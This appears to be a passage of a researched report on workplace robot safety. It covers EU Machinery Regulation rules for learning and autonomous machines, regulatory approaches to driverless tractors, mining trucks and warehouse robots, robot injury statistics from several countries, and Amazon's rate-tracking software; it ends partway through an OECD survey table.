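Fant-Male and Pieters (2025), in *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, examined 80 studies of robots that adapt to individual workers, for example by matching their pace. Adaptation could make collisions rarer, but unpredictable movements could make errors more dangerous. They conclude that such robots need new risk assessment methods and that the research has given safety little attention.

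Travel creates hazards even when the software never changes. Braking distance depends on the load, the slope and whether the floor is wet. A fixed robot can pin someone only against objects within its reach, like the steel pole in the 1984 accident, while a vehicle can pin someone against any wall, rack or parked truck on its route.

### The EU's new Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Unlike a directive, it binds manufacturers directly, without the need for national legislation. Dealers may still sell machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market under the old rules before that date.

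Industry groups tried to delay parts of the Regulation. A joint paper from September 2025, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), warned that companies and authorities might interpret the new requirements differently. *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the European machine tool makers' association CECIMO, focused on cybersecurity and complained that the relevant standards were not expected until late 2026. The EU amended the Regulation in July 2026 but did not change the starting date.

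The complaint about standards is partly justified. *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from an April meeting of the EU's machinery expert group, record a review of about 670 existing standards. The Commission plans to attach restrictions to standards that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A manufacturer could then follow an accepted standard in full and still have to show separately that its AI meets the law.

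### Learning within fixed limits

The European Union's new rules allow a machine to learn as long as it does not weaken its own protections. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment and prevent the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A picking robot may therefore learn a better grip or a quicker route between two bins, but not to stop closer to people.

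For machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", the control system must also meet these conditions:

- It keeps the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- It records data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the manufacturer must provide for keeping that data for a year.
- It allows someone to correct the machine at any time.

The risk assessment must cover how the manufacturer intends the machine to evolve, including hazards that are foreseeable when it goes on sale. It does not cover behaviour nobody foresaw, so the limit on task and movement space matters more. Where relevant, the machine must also give operators an explanation they can understand of what it is about to do and why.

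Separate rules cover software updates. The machine must keep a five-year log of safety software uploaded after sale, but only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance to a national authority. This provision gives employers no right to the log. However, the machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, so an employer could notice a changed version even if the supplier did not announce the update.

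Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A physical or digital change counts if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain safety measures. These are either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Retraining a robot on an employer's own data could count as a substantial modification. An update that makes a machine somewhat more dangerous without requiring any of those measures would not.

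### When an outside body must assess the machine

Most manufacturers check their own compliance. The European Union lists the exceptions in a two-part annex. Manufacturers of products in Part B, such as metal presses with manual loading and devices that detect people, can still assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers of products in the six Part A categories must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. That body may examine a sample of the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or check each machine individually.

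Two categories in Part A concern machine learning. One covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". The other covers machines with such systems built in, but only those systems need outside assessment. Part A does not list industrial robots or driverless vehicles as such. If a learned model steers a warehouse robot but a conventional laser scanner and safety circuit stop it, the manufacturer can normally assess the robot without an outside assessor.

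The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Suppose a company trains a camera system to recognise people, then freezes the model before selling it. A strict reading would exempt the system from Part A because its behaviour does not evolve at work, even though failing to recognise a crouching worker would be just as dangerous as it would be in a system that keeps learning. Manufacturers and notified bodies will need to agree on whether Part A covers frozen models.

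The Commission may move a category from one part to the other. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. Learned safety functions currently meet both of these conditions, so good standards alone would not necessarily move them out of Part A.

### How the AI Act now treats machinery

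The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would also have applied its requirements for high-risk systems to many of these products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that from 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a different section of the Act's annex, so that only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to AI in machines. The Act's rules on software that manages workers are separate.

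The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of an anti-collision device that uses AI. The device's manufacturer should not need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the change came at short notice and remained contentious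 for a long time.

From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, the main protection will be the Regulation's own provisions on learning machines, which are less extensive than the AI Act's. For example, they do not require anyone to monitor how an AI system performs across all the sites that use it, a duty the Commission must add.

### Machines without a driver

The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as machines that carry out their essential safety functions in their working area without permanent interaction with an operator. Such a machine must either work inside a zone with a protected perimeter or detect people and obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment calls for it.

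Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. The supervisor can stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position, but only while its protective devices are working and the supervisor can see its working area, directly or through a camera. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is off. The control system must perform the safety functions itself, so a careless order from the supervisor should not make the machine hit someone.

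*The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery association CEMA, explains what the supervisor and working-area rules mean for farm robots. The Regulation excludes tractors that fall under the EU's separate tractor legislation, though it covers machinery mounted on them. A self-driving weeding robot can therefore fall under different safety rules from a self-driving tractor that pulls a weeder through the same field.

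### California's rule on tractors

California's farm safety rules, in section 3441 of Title 8 of the state's regulations, require self-propelled equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The rule dates from the 1970s. An exception lets a worker control a furrow-following machine from beside it, within ten feet of the controls, if it moves no faster than two miles an hour. Federal OSHA's farm standards have no equivalent requirement.

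Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors that can drive themselves, petitioned the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to change the rule. Supporters argued that it is safest to have no one in the seat, because a driver can die when a tractor overturns and breathes in dust and pesticides all day. They also pointed to a shortage of farm labour and to cameras that can stop the tractor when a person comes near.

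Opponents were concerned about farmworkers outside the cab, who kneel, crouch under vines and stand behind foliage, where a camera may not recognise them. A driver can notice people the sensors miss. Labour advocates and state safety officials considered the evidence too limited to show that the technology protected workers as well as a driver did.

The Board denied the petition in June 2022, leaving the rule unchanged. It can revisit the question if someone files another petition, so growers need to check the current text before running a tractor with nobody aboard. Both sides had reasonable safety arguments, but the arguments concerned different people. Removing the driver eliminates one person's exposure to rollovers, and elimination ranks highest in the hierarchy of controls, but it may increase the risk to everyone on foot.

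### Driverless trucks in Western Australian mines

Rio Tinto began running driverless haul trucks in the Pilbara, an iron ore region of Western Australia, in 2008. Hundreds now work in the state. The mining regulator's 2015 code of practice, *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia*, applies the ordinary risk assessment process to these fleets and does not require a driver.

Most of the controls keep people and trucks apart. The mine restricts entry to a marked autonomous area. Vehicles with drivers carry positioning equipment so the control system can locate them and the trucks can give way. Trucks stop if they detect an obstacle or lose communication, and people in the area can trigger an emergency stop by radio. The mine also needs trained controllers and a procedure for managing changes to roads, software and working methods.

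The separation has not been perfect. In August 2014 a driverless truck turned at an intersection into the path of a water cart with a driver aboard. The truck detected the cart and reacted, but too late to avoid a collision. The driver escaped serious injury. The regulator's incident report criticised how the mine had managed changes to roads in the control system and found that the cart's driver did not have a good view of the truck's planned path.

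Two collisions between mining trucks in early 2019 involved no people. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, a driverless truck hit a parked one at low speed, and the company denied that the autonomous system had failed. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, two driverless trucks collided after heavy rain. Rio Tinto said in 2018 that, by its own count, its driverless trucks had caused no injuries since their introduction. The 2019 collisions fit the general pattern that keeping people away from the trucks prevented injuries even when the trucks crashed.

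### Warehouse robots, and robots that fall over

Warehouses cannot keep people out so easily. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires the trucks to detect people in their path and stop. Where a truck passes too close to a wall or rack for a person to stand safely between them, the standard also requires the site to treat the area as a hazard zone and take extra measures, such as slowing the truck.

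The American R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, including those with an arm on a moving base. Part 1, from 2020, is for manufacturers, and Part 2, from 2023, is for the integrators who install the robots at a site. A robot that drives up to a shelf and reaches into it has the hazards of both a vehicle and an arm, and its arm can reach beyond the area that the base's scanners cover.

All these standards treat stopping as the safe response, because a wheeled truck that loses power normally stays where it is. But a two-legged robot needs its motors to stand, so it falls if they lose power.

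A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres as it falls releases about 470 joules. That is nearly 300 times the roughly 1.6 joules that chest tissue absorbs in a brief blow at the specification's 280-newton limit. A person underneath would not absorb all of the robot's energy, but an emergency stop that makes the robot fall could still injure them.

The European Union's requirements are hard for a standing humanoid to meet all at once. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its moving parts. It must also be stable enough not to fall, and an interruption in the power supply must not create a hazard. The Regulation does allow an operational stop that keeps the power on, provided the machine monitors the stop. An emergency stop may also trigger protective movements first, so a humanoid could kneel or sit before switching off. That takes time and working motors,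 so it does not help when the battery or a joint fails.

ISO has started work on a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, ISO 25785-1, which was still a working draft in 2025. Until such a standard exists, the safest arrangement is a fence or an empty area at least as wide as the robot is tall, with some margin in case it moves forward as it falls.

Driverless vehicles have a milder version of the problem. A haul truck that stops on a ramp or just beyond a bend becomes an obstacle for the next driver, which is one reason to let a supervisor move a machine to a safe position as well as stop it.

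### Three answers to the same uncertainty

California's rule forbids the driverless operation of tractors until their makers prove it safe. This puts the burden of proof on the companies that know the technology best, and it protects workers while the evidence is missing. It also makes that evidence hard to collect, because makers cannot show how a tractor behaves around Californian farmworkers without running it near them. A ban works better if it allows supervised trials, under conditions the regulator sets and with results it can see.

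Western Australia relied mainly on keeping people and self-driving trucks apart. The great advantage of separation is that nobody has to prove a truck will recognise every person. But it depends on controlling the roads, the gates and the equipment in each vehicle, which a mine can do and a vineyard at harvest mostly cannot. Separation is weakest at the boundary, where people enter for maintenance, road watering or inspection. The 2014 collision happened in this kind of situation.

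The EU permits driverless and learning machines on conditions that vary with the risk. This approach can be used where people and machines have to mix, but it depends on detection systems that work, notified bodies competent to judge machine learning, and standards that are not all finished. The rules start in January 2027, so there is no record yet of how well they work. Of the three approaches, separating people from machines has been tested most in practice, so it is the sensible default wherever the work allows it. The remaining cases have to rely on conditional permission, and regulators will learn whether it works only if they find out about near misses as well as injuries.

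## How many workers have robots hurt, and how?

Nobody knows how many workers robots have injured. Official injury records in the United States long had no category for robots, so researchers have had to search written accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". The resulting counts are incomplete, but people get hurt in largely the same ways across them. Many accidents happen when someone reaches or climbs in to clear a jam, clean a sensor or make an adjustment, and the machine moves. To study whether robots make work safer overall, economists have compared injury rates in places that adopted many robots and places that adopted few.

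### Deaths in the United States

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles a census of fatal injuries at work from death certificates, compensation reports, news stories and other documents. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the census's accident descriptions for about a dozen terms and read every match to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years, 19 in the first half of the period and 22 in the second.

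Most of these deaths involved traditional factory robots. Thirty-four of the robots were stationary and seven were mobile. In 32 cases the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. Thirty-two deaths happened in manufacturing, and at least 29 happened at employers with more than 100 workers. Ohio and Michigan, both centres of car making, had six deaths each.

Someone was maintaining the robot in at least 24 of the 41 cases. Of the 17 whose descriptions gave the kind of maintenance, 12 involved freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The recorded share of deaths that involved maintenance rose from 42% before 2005 to 73% afterwards, but maintenance did not necessarily become more dangerous. Earlier descriptions were less detailed, particularly before the Bureau allowed more space for them in 2011, and probably omit some maintenance work.

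### Severe injuries and compensation claims

Since January 2015, OSHA has required employers to report any work-related death, amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

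A sensor that reliably detects a standing person may miss a hand at the edge of a fixture or a foot beside a wheel. Sanders and colleagues therefore call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet.

Compensation claims also cover less serious injuries. In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched claims to Ohio's state insurance fund, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. They used a longer list of search terms than Layne did, including misspellings such as "robto", and found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each one and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related, an average of 54 a year.

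Most injuries were minor, and the median claim cost $532. In 917 claims (85%), the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days. The other 159 claims accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million total cost, and claims from six people who could never work again accounted for 49%.

| What happened | Claims | Share of claims | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with objects or equipment | 623 | 58% | 41% |
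| Overexertion and bodily reaction | 222 | 21% | 27% |
| Falls, slips and trips | 114 | 11% | 30% |
| Everything else | 117 | 11% | 2% |

Overexertion includes strains from lifting robot components and from repeatedly loading parts into a machine. These injuries, and most of the falls, happen without a collision, so the separation distances and force limits in the robot standards don't prevent them. At least 98 claims, about 9%, came from temporary agency workers placed in manufacturing, who may know the site less well and have had less training.

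Suresh and colleagues classified 815 claims (76%) as collaborative, and their abstract describes most claims as involving robotic arms "for collaborative applications" in a shared workspace. Collaborative robots (cobots) may have caused a smaller share of the injuries. Two reviewers read accident narratives of one to three sentences and looked for applications such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding, and a conventional welding robot could fit that description. The claims also go back to 2001, before cobots were common and fifteen years before ISO published its specification for them. The reviewers could not tell whether the robot had a cage in 55% of claims, while 31% involved a robot without one and 14% a robot with one.

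Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, but they had no reliable count of the workers exposed. Ohio also lost many factory jobs after 2001, and the last year in the data was the first year of the pandemic. The paper also describes service-sector claims as rising, but they rose only from six in 2001 to eight in 2020, which chance could easily explain.

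### South Korea

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 robot accidents from 2009 to 2019, about 34 a year, collected from labour ministry statistics and investigation reports. Its yearly figures need some caution, because it gives 2007, before its data begin, as the year with the fewest accidents.

In 191 accidents (52%) the robot trapped or crushed part of someone's body, and in another 134 (36%) it collided with them. The injuries were mostly to hands and fingers (31%), the head and face (24%), and the neck, shoulders and chest (22%).

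Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents and installation or preparation for 11%. The remaining 46% happened during operation, largely when normal work was interrupted. Typical cases involved someone removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, checking the condition of products, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved.

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour, most often going too close to a dangerous part. They trace this behaviour to heavy workloads, tight deadlines, fatigue and poor communication. The connection is plausible, but much of it is their interpretation of accident records, which rarely establish why someone hurried.

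The paper's comparison with three actual risk assessments from large Korean electronics manufacturers is more useful. One assessment covered a line where workers load camera modules for a robot without a barrier between them. It listed 27 hazards: 21 mechanical, four electrical and two ergonomic. None of the three considered job stress or how the work was organised, either of which can give workers a reason to reach into the machine. Three cases cannot represent a whole country's practice, but they show that an assessment can cover the machine in detail and still omit such reasons.

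### Machines that had stopped but were not switched off

Some of the clearest evidence comes from investigations of single accidents. NIOSH and several states run the Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) programme, which tries to establish what happened and how to prevent it. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, summarises Washington State's work on a driverless forklift and on demolition robots. The state issued recommendations on both in the summer of 2019 (Claims Journal, 2019).

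The forklift operated in a water bottling company's warehouse, navigating by lasers and reflectors. If its sensors detected an object in its path, it sounded an alarm and stopped, then drove on automatically once someone removed the object. The manufacturer's instructions were to press the emergency stop before removing the object.

In 2015 a 45-year-old dock coordinator heard a forklift's alarm. Investigators believe he tried to pull away a piece of plastic stuck to the forks without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling beneath the raised forks, where the sensor could not detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted and lowered its forks, crushing him against the vehicle.

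The forklift's sensor worked as designed, but it did not cover the place where someone would go to clear a fault, which was dangerous because the forklift restarted automatically. Washington recommended that employers write the manufacturer's rule into their procedures, train workers and make spot checks. These are all administrative controls, near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. Designing the forklift so that someone had to restart it from where they could see it clearly would have been an engineering control, and would not have relied on workers remembering a rule.

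Operators steered the demolition robots by remote control. One operator wore the controller at his waist. When he went to move the robot's power cable, he bumped the controller against the machine, which moved and pinned him against a wall. The other stood in a tight space between a robot and an excavation wall while breaking concrete. As he put more pressure on the tool, one of the robot's stabilizing legs lifted, then came down on his foot, breaking bones and damaging nerves. Washington advised operators to stay outside a defined risk zone unless the robot was in emergency stop or had no power. It also suggested devices that warn when a worker is too close.

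Layne describes a similar accident at an injection moulding machine, which began its cycle automatically while a worker was on top of the robot looking for maintenance tools. To prevent deaths around traditional robots, Layne recommends enforcing the guarded area, shutting off all power, and using lockout, in which the person doing the work locks the power off so that nobody can restart the machine. These measures would prevent many of the deaths but not every injury, because in 19% of the Ohio claims the robot had no power. Some fault-finding also requires the robot to move, so the person has to rely on slow speeds and a switch that stops the arm when released.

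### Why the totals are too low

Each count includes only accidents that pass a particular threshold and that someone recorded in words a researcher could find.

| Source | Accidents included | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Layne: 41 deaths, 1992–2017 | Fatal injuries with a search term in the description | Deaths described in other words |
| Sanders and colleagues: 77 accidents, 2015–2022 | Injuries serious enough for the severe injury reports | Less serious injuries, and states that run their own safety programmes |
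| Suresh and colleagues: 1,076 claims, 2001–2020 | Claims to Ohio's state insurance fund | Self-insured employers, the self-employed, and injuries for which nobody claimed |
| Lee and colleagues: 369 accidents, 2009–2019 | Accidents in official statistics and investigation reports | Gradual harm, such as hearing loss and injuries from vibration |

The count depends heavily on the reporting threshold. Sanders and colleagues found about ten accidents a year in the severe injury reports, while Ohio alone averaged eight claims a year in which the worker missed at least eight days. If a hospital treats a worker's broken wrist without admitting them, the employer need not report the injury under OSHA's severe injury rule, even though the worker may miss weeks of work. Michigan, which tied for the most deaths in Layne's study, runs its own safety programme, so its accidents do not appear in OSHA's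 published reports. The Ohio fund misses employers that insure themselves, as very large ones tend to do, and these probably include some of the heaviest users of robots.

Keyword searches miss still more cases. Layne did not search for "manipulator" or "effector", two technical terms for parts of a robot, and believes the result is an undercount. Searches also return accidents that did not involve robots, such as a death whose description mentions robots only as part of the victim's usual job. In the Ohio study, more than half of the initial matches did not involve a robot.

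Researchers needed these searches because the standard US classification of injuries did not identify robots separately. For example, it grouped surgical robots with other medical equipment. The classification changed with the 2023 data, according to the National Safety Council's *Contact Incidents*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Request for Comment* on the 2020 draft gives drones and self-driving vehicles as examples of new categories but does not mention industrial robots, so injuries from factory arms may still be hard to separate from those involving other machinery.

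The draft also added a category for what the worker was doing, which could help identify maintenance accidents. But the Bureau planned to use it only for deaths and had no plans to add it to its survey of non-fatal injuries, which samples about 230,000 workplaces. According to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025), in December 2025 OSHA for the first time added standard codes to the accident descriptions in employers' injury logs, starting with the 2023 data. The codes should make the logs easier to search, but comparisons with years before 2023 need caution because the categories have changed.

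Better codes would not be enough to calculate an injury rate for robots, because no agency counts the hours people spend within reach of one. Those hours would have to replace total hours worked in OSHA's usual formula, which multiplies the number of injuries by 200,000 and divides by hours worked to give injuries per 100 full-time workers in a year.

The number of robots is a poor measure of workers' exposure to them. Between 1993 and 2017, annual installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, while US deaths stayed at one or two a year, so deaths per robot probably fell. But a fenced robot exposes nobody until someone opens the gate, while a cobot may work beside the same person for a whole shift. If cobots replaced fenced robots, exposure could rise even if the number of robots stayed the same.

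### Do robots make workplaces safer overall?

Robots account for a tiny share of deaths at work. *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) says private employers in the United States reported more than 5,000 deaths in 2019. Layne found fewer than two robot deaths a year. Robots can affect safety much more by taking over dangerous jobs and changing the jobs that remain.

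Gihleb and colleagues compared US commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work, from 2005 to 2011. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from the growth of robots in different industries, and combined this with OSHA records of injuries at individual workplaces. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, and by 1.75 in manufacturing.

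The injury measure is a rate per worker, so a smaller workforce alone doesn't explain the fall. A change in the mix of jobs may explain part of it. If a robot takes over a factory's most dangerous job, the average rate falls even if nobody else's work becomes safer. The OSHA data also covered only about 1% of workplaces each year, mostly in hazardous industries, and ended in 2011, before cobots and warehouse robots were widespread.

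The same increase in exposure raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5% and the number of days on which people reported poor mental health by 14.9%, but had no significant effect on suicide. Gihleb and colleagues suggest that job losses and the fear of them caused these increases. In Germany, where robots caused fewer job losses, exposure reduced physically intense work by 4% and disability by 5%, and had no significant effect on mental health. A factory's injury rate excludes people who have lost their jobs to robots, so it can fall while their health gets worse.

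Later studies in other countries also found fewer injuries. De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic (2025), in *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, linked a 10% increase in robots in European manufacturing to a 1.96% fall in injuries. The study covered 18 countries from 2011 to 2019, according to Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies*. The benefit appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries where industrial relations gave workers strong protection, so employers elsewhere may not see the same benefit from buying robots.

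The European result for deaths is less certain. De Simone and colleagues report that 10% more robots reduced deaths by only 0.066%, a much smaller effect than for injuries. But *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, a summary from the robot industry's international federation (IFR), links the growth in robots to falls of about 4.3% in the death rate and 3.2% in the injury rate. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same growth in robots, so the finding on injuries is safer to use.

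An Italian study, *Robot Adoption and Occupational Health* (2025), found that robots reduced both fatal and non-fatal accidents between 2008 and 2018, especially among men. Companies that buy robots may also be modernising in other ways that prevent accidents, so the study used the spread of robots in Japan and South Korea to isolate the part of Italian adoption that came from advances in the technology. It attributes the reduction to workers moving to safer and less physically demanding tasks.

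The largest estimates come from China, where the number of industrial robots rose from about 127,000 in 2013 to 757,000 in 2019. VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025) summarises research that attributes a 68.5% reduction in workplace accidents and a 71% reduction in deaths to robots. These are presumably shares of the total decline, because the death rate fell by only 51%. Even so, they are surprisingly large shares for one factory technology, since the decline also covers construction and mining. The results held when the researchers excluded cities with many miners, but other safety improvements in the same cities could account for part of the effect.

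Suresh and colleagues cite research on developing countries that found that injury rates rose in the first years after robots arrived and fell later as safety regulation took hold. This fits the European finding that the benefits depend on how well a country protects its workers.

Together, these studies make it likely that industrial robots reduced injuries in manufacturing, but they agree partly because they are similar. The American, European and Chinese studies all used the same federation's robot data and estimated how exposed a place or industry was to robots, without observing whether particular workers worked near one. They also mainly concern factory robots, which tend to take over heavy or dangerous tasks.

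### Amazon's warehouses

In a robotic Amazon warehouse, mobile robots typically bring shelves to a worker, who stands at a station and picks items from them. The worker walks and lifts less but repeats the same movements more often.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The study covered more than 140 US warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries were those that made the employee miss work, while non-severe ones typically led to lighter duties or reassignment (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025). The increase in non-severe injuries was greatest at busy times such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays.

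Earlier reports appeared to find the opposite for serious injuries. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) covered an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, which used company records to find that the serious injury rate was more than 50% higher at robotic warehouses. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* gives a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54% above the rate at other sites.

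These findings are compatible because Reveal and the coalition counted an injury as serious if it led to time off or restricted duties. Suppose a conventional warehouse has two lost-time injuries and four light-duty injuries per 100 workers. If lost-time injuries fell 40% and light-duty injuries rose 77%, the rates would be 1.2 and 7.1. The total would rise from 6 to 8.3, or by 38%, although fewer people missed work.

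Amazon says its robots improve safety by reducing walking, bending and twisting. It reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had a 15% lower rate of recordable injuries and an 18% lower rate of lost-time injuries than its other sites (Retail Brew, *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure*, 2023). Responding to an earlier Reveal report, the company said nothing was more important to it than health and safety (Carrier Management, 2020).

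Amazon's lost-time figure agrees with the academic study, but its lower rate for all recordable injuries is hard to reconcile with the study's 77% rise in less severe ones. Conditions may have improved by 2022, after the period the study covers. Amazon's figures also simply compare sites, which may differ in other ways, such as the size of the goods they handle. The study's working-paper version, by Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), compares changes over time between groups of warehouses, so lasting differences between sites should not distort the result. This makes the study the stronger evidence for 2016 to 2020, but not for later years.

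Whether an injury counts as severe also depends partly on management. If an employer finds light work for a picker with a strained shoulder, the picker loses no working time and the injury counts as non-severe. If sites with robots offer light work more readily, that could explain some of the apparent shift from severe to non-severe injuries. It would not explain the whole increase in non-severe injuries, because Burtch and colleagues found that a faster pace of work was at least partly responsible.

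Workers' accounts support that explanation. The researchers analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse staff, and those at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting but more repetitive. Some reported that they had to pick two to three times as many items as workers at other sites. When robots bring the shelves to workers, walking no longer limits how fast they can pick, so the employer can set a higher target.

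## Does software that assigns and times work injure people?

Software that assigns and times work probably contributes to injuries where the work is repetitive and physical, the pace is high and workers face discipline for falling behind. A higher picking target changes how people work only if their output is measured against it, and in large warehouses software does the measuring. Many more studies link such software to stress and lost autonomy than to injury, but most of those studies surveyed people only once. Very few have separated the effect of the software from the effect of the lifting, bending and twisting it directs.

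### From a scanner to a strained back

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), describes how the process works at Amazon. The staff interviewed 135 workers and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from them.

The system records the time of each item a worker scans. It uses these times to calculate the worker's rate in items per hour and the average number of seconds between scans, which Amazon calls "takt time". It also adds up "unknown idle time", when the worker is inactive without an accepted reason.

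Of four pickers at robotic warehouses who described their targets, three said 350 items an hour and one said 450. At 450, a worker has eight seconds to find each item, take it off the shelf, turn and put it in a bin. Over a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks, the worker repeats those movements 4,050 times.

| Task | Target per hour | Seconds per item | Repetitions in nine hours |
|---|---|---|---|
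| Picking, usual target | 350 | 10.3 | 3,150 |
| Picking, highest target | 450 | 8 | 4,050 |
| Sealing small envelopes by machine | 600 | 6 | 5,400 |

These averages leave little room for pauses. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans across the whole shift, including any time spent stretching, using the toilet or dealing with a broken machine. If he left his station for ten minutes, he would have to scan an item every 10.8 seconds for the rest of the hour to catch up.

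Workers can face discipline for idle time as well as for low speed. In December 2023 a worker in Washington State had 48 minutes of idle time in one morning and explained that he had gone to the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and gave him a written warning for the other 34. Further warnings can lead to dismissal.

Amazon compares each worker's weekly speed with that of others doing the same job at the same site, and may discipline the slowest 5%. Someone is always in the slowest 5%, so workers have a reason to speed up even when everyone is already fast. A 2020 Amazon document limited this effect by allowing discipline only if the worker's rate was also no more than half the target. The committee did not know whether that condition still applied.

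Amazon says that it has no fixed quotas and dismisses very few people for low speed. Its targets do vary between sites and seasons, but a worker who risks discipline for missing a target has a quota in practice.

Workers told the committee that they kept up by skipping slower, safer methods, such as using a ladder properly or asking a colleague to help with a heavy box. Some also sped up voluntarily. Many workstations have games that reward speed, and according to an internal tool for auditing workers' performance, the games raised productivity by 20%.

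*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is based on a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers, including interviews with 16 of them. It draws on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who observed factory workers turning their quotas into a game that relieved boredom and raised the employer's output. The Amazon workers had "tricks" for coping with the tracking system. They also described gaps between the work they did and the work the system recorded, which a person then had to resolve.

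Physical harm depends on force, posture, repetition and duration. The software mainly controls repetition, while the goods and workstations largely determine force and posture. A chart in Amazon's ergonomics procedure rates musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons, nerves or joints) as "very likely" when a worker repeats a movement often and for much of the shift. Amazon tells workers to lift between mid-thigh and mid-chest, but some of its shelves are nine inches off the floor. Amazon found in an internal analysis that picking up packages of more than 30 pounds from that height put unsafe strain on the lower back.

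Musculoskeletal disorders accounted for 45% of Amazon's recordable injuries in 2021 and 57% in 2023. The share rose partly because other injuries fell. Applying these shares to Amazon's overall warehouse injury rates gives roughly 3.4 such disorders per 100 workers in 2021 and 3.7 in 2023.

Such software can also harm workers through stress. In a standard model of stress at work, proposed by the sociologist Robert Karasek in 1979, strain is greatest in jobs that combine high demands with little control over how to meet them. Software that sets the pace and dictates the next task can raise demands and reduce control at the same time. Researchers have linked psychosocial risks, meaning risks to health from how work is organised, to heart disease and musculoskeletal disorders as well as to poor mental health.

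### How common these systems are, and how few need AI

The OECD surveyed employers for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). According to Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States reported in the summer of 2024 whether their workplace used any of 15 kinds of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

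| Firms using software to | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Do at least one of the 15 tasks | 90% | 79% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
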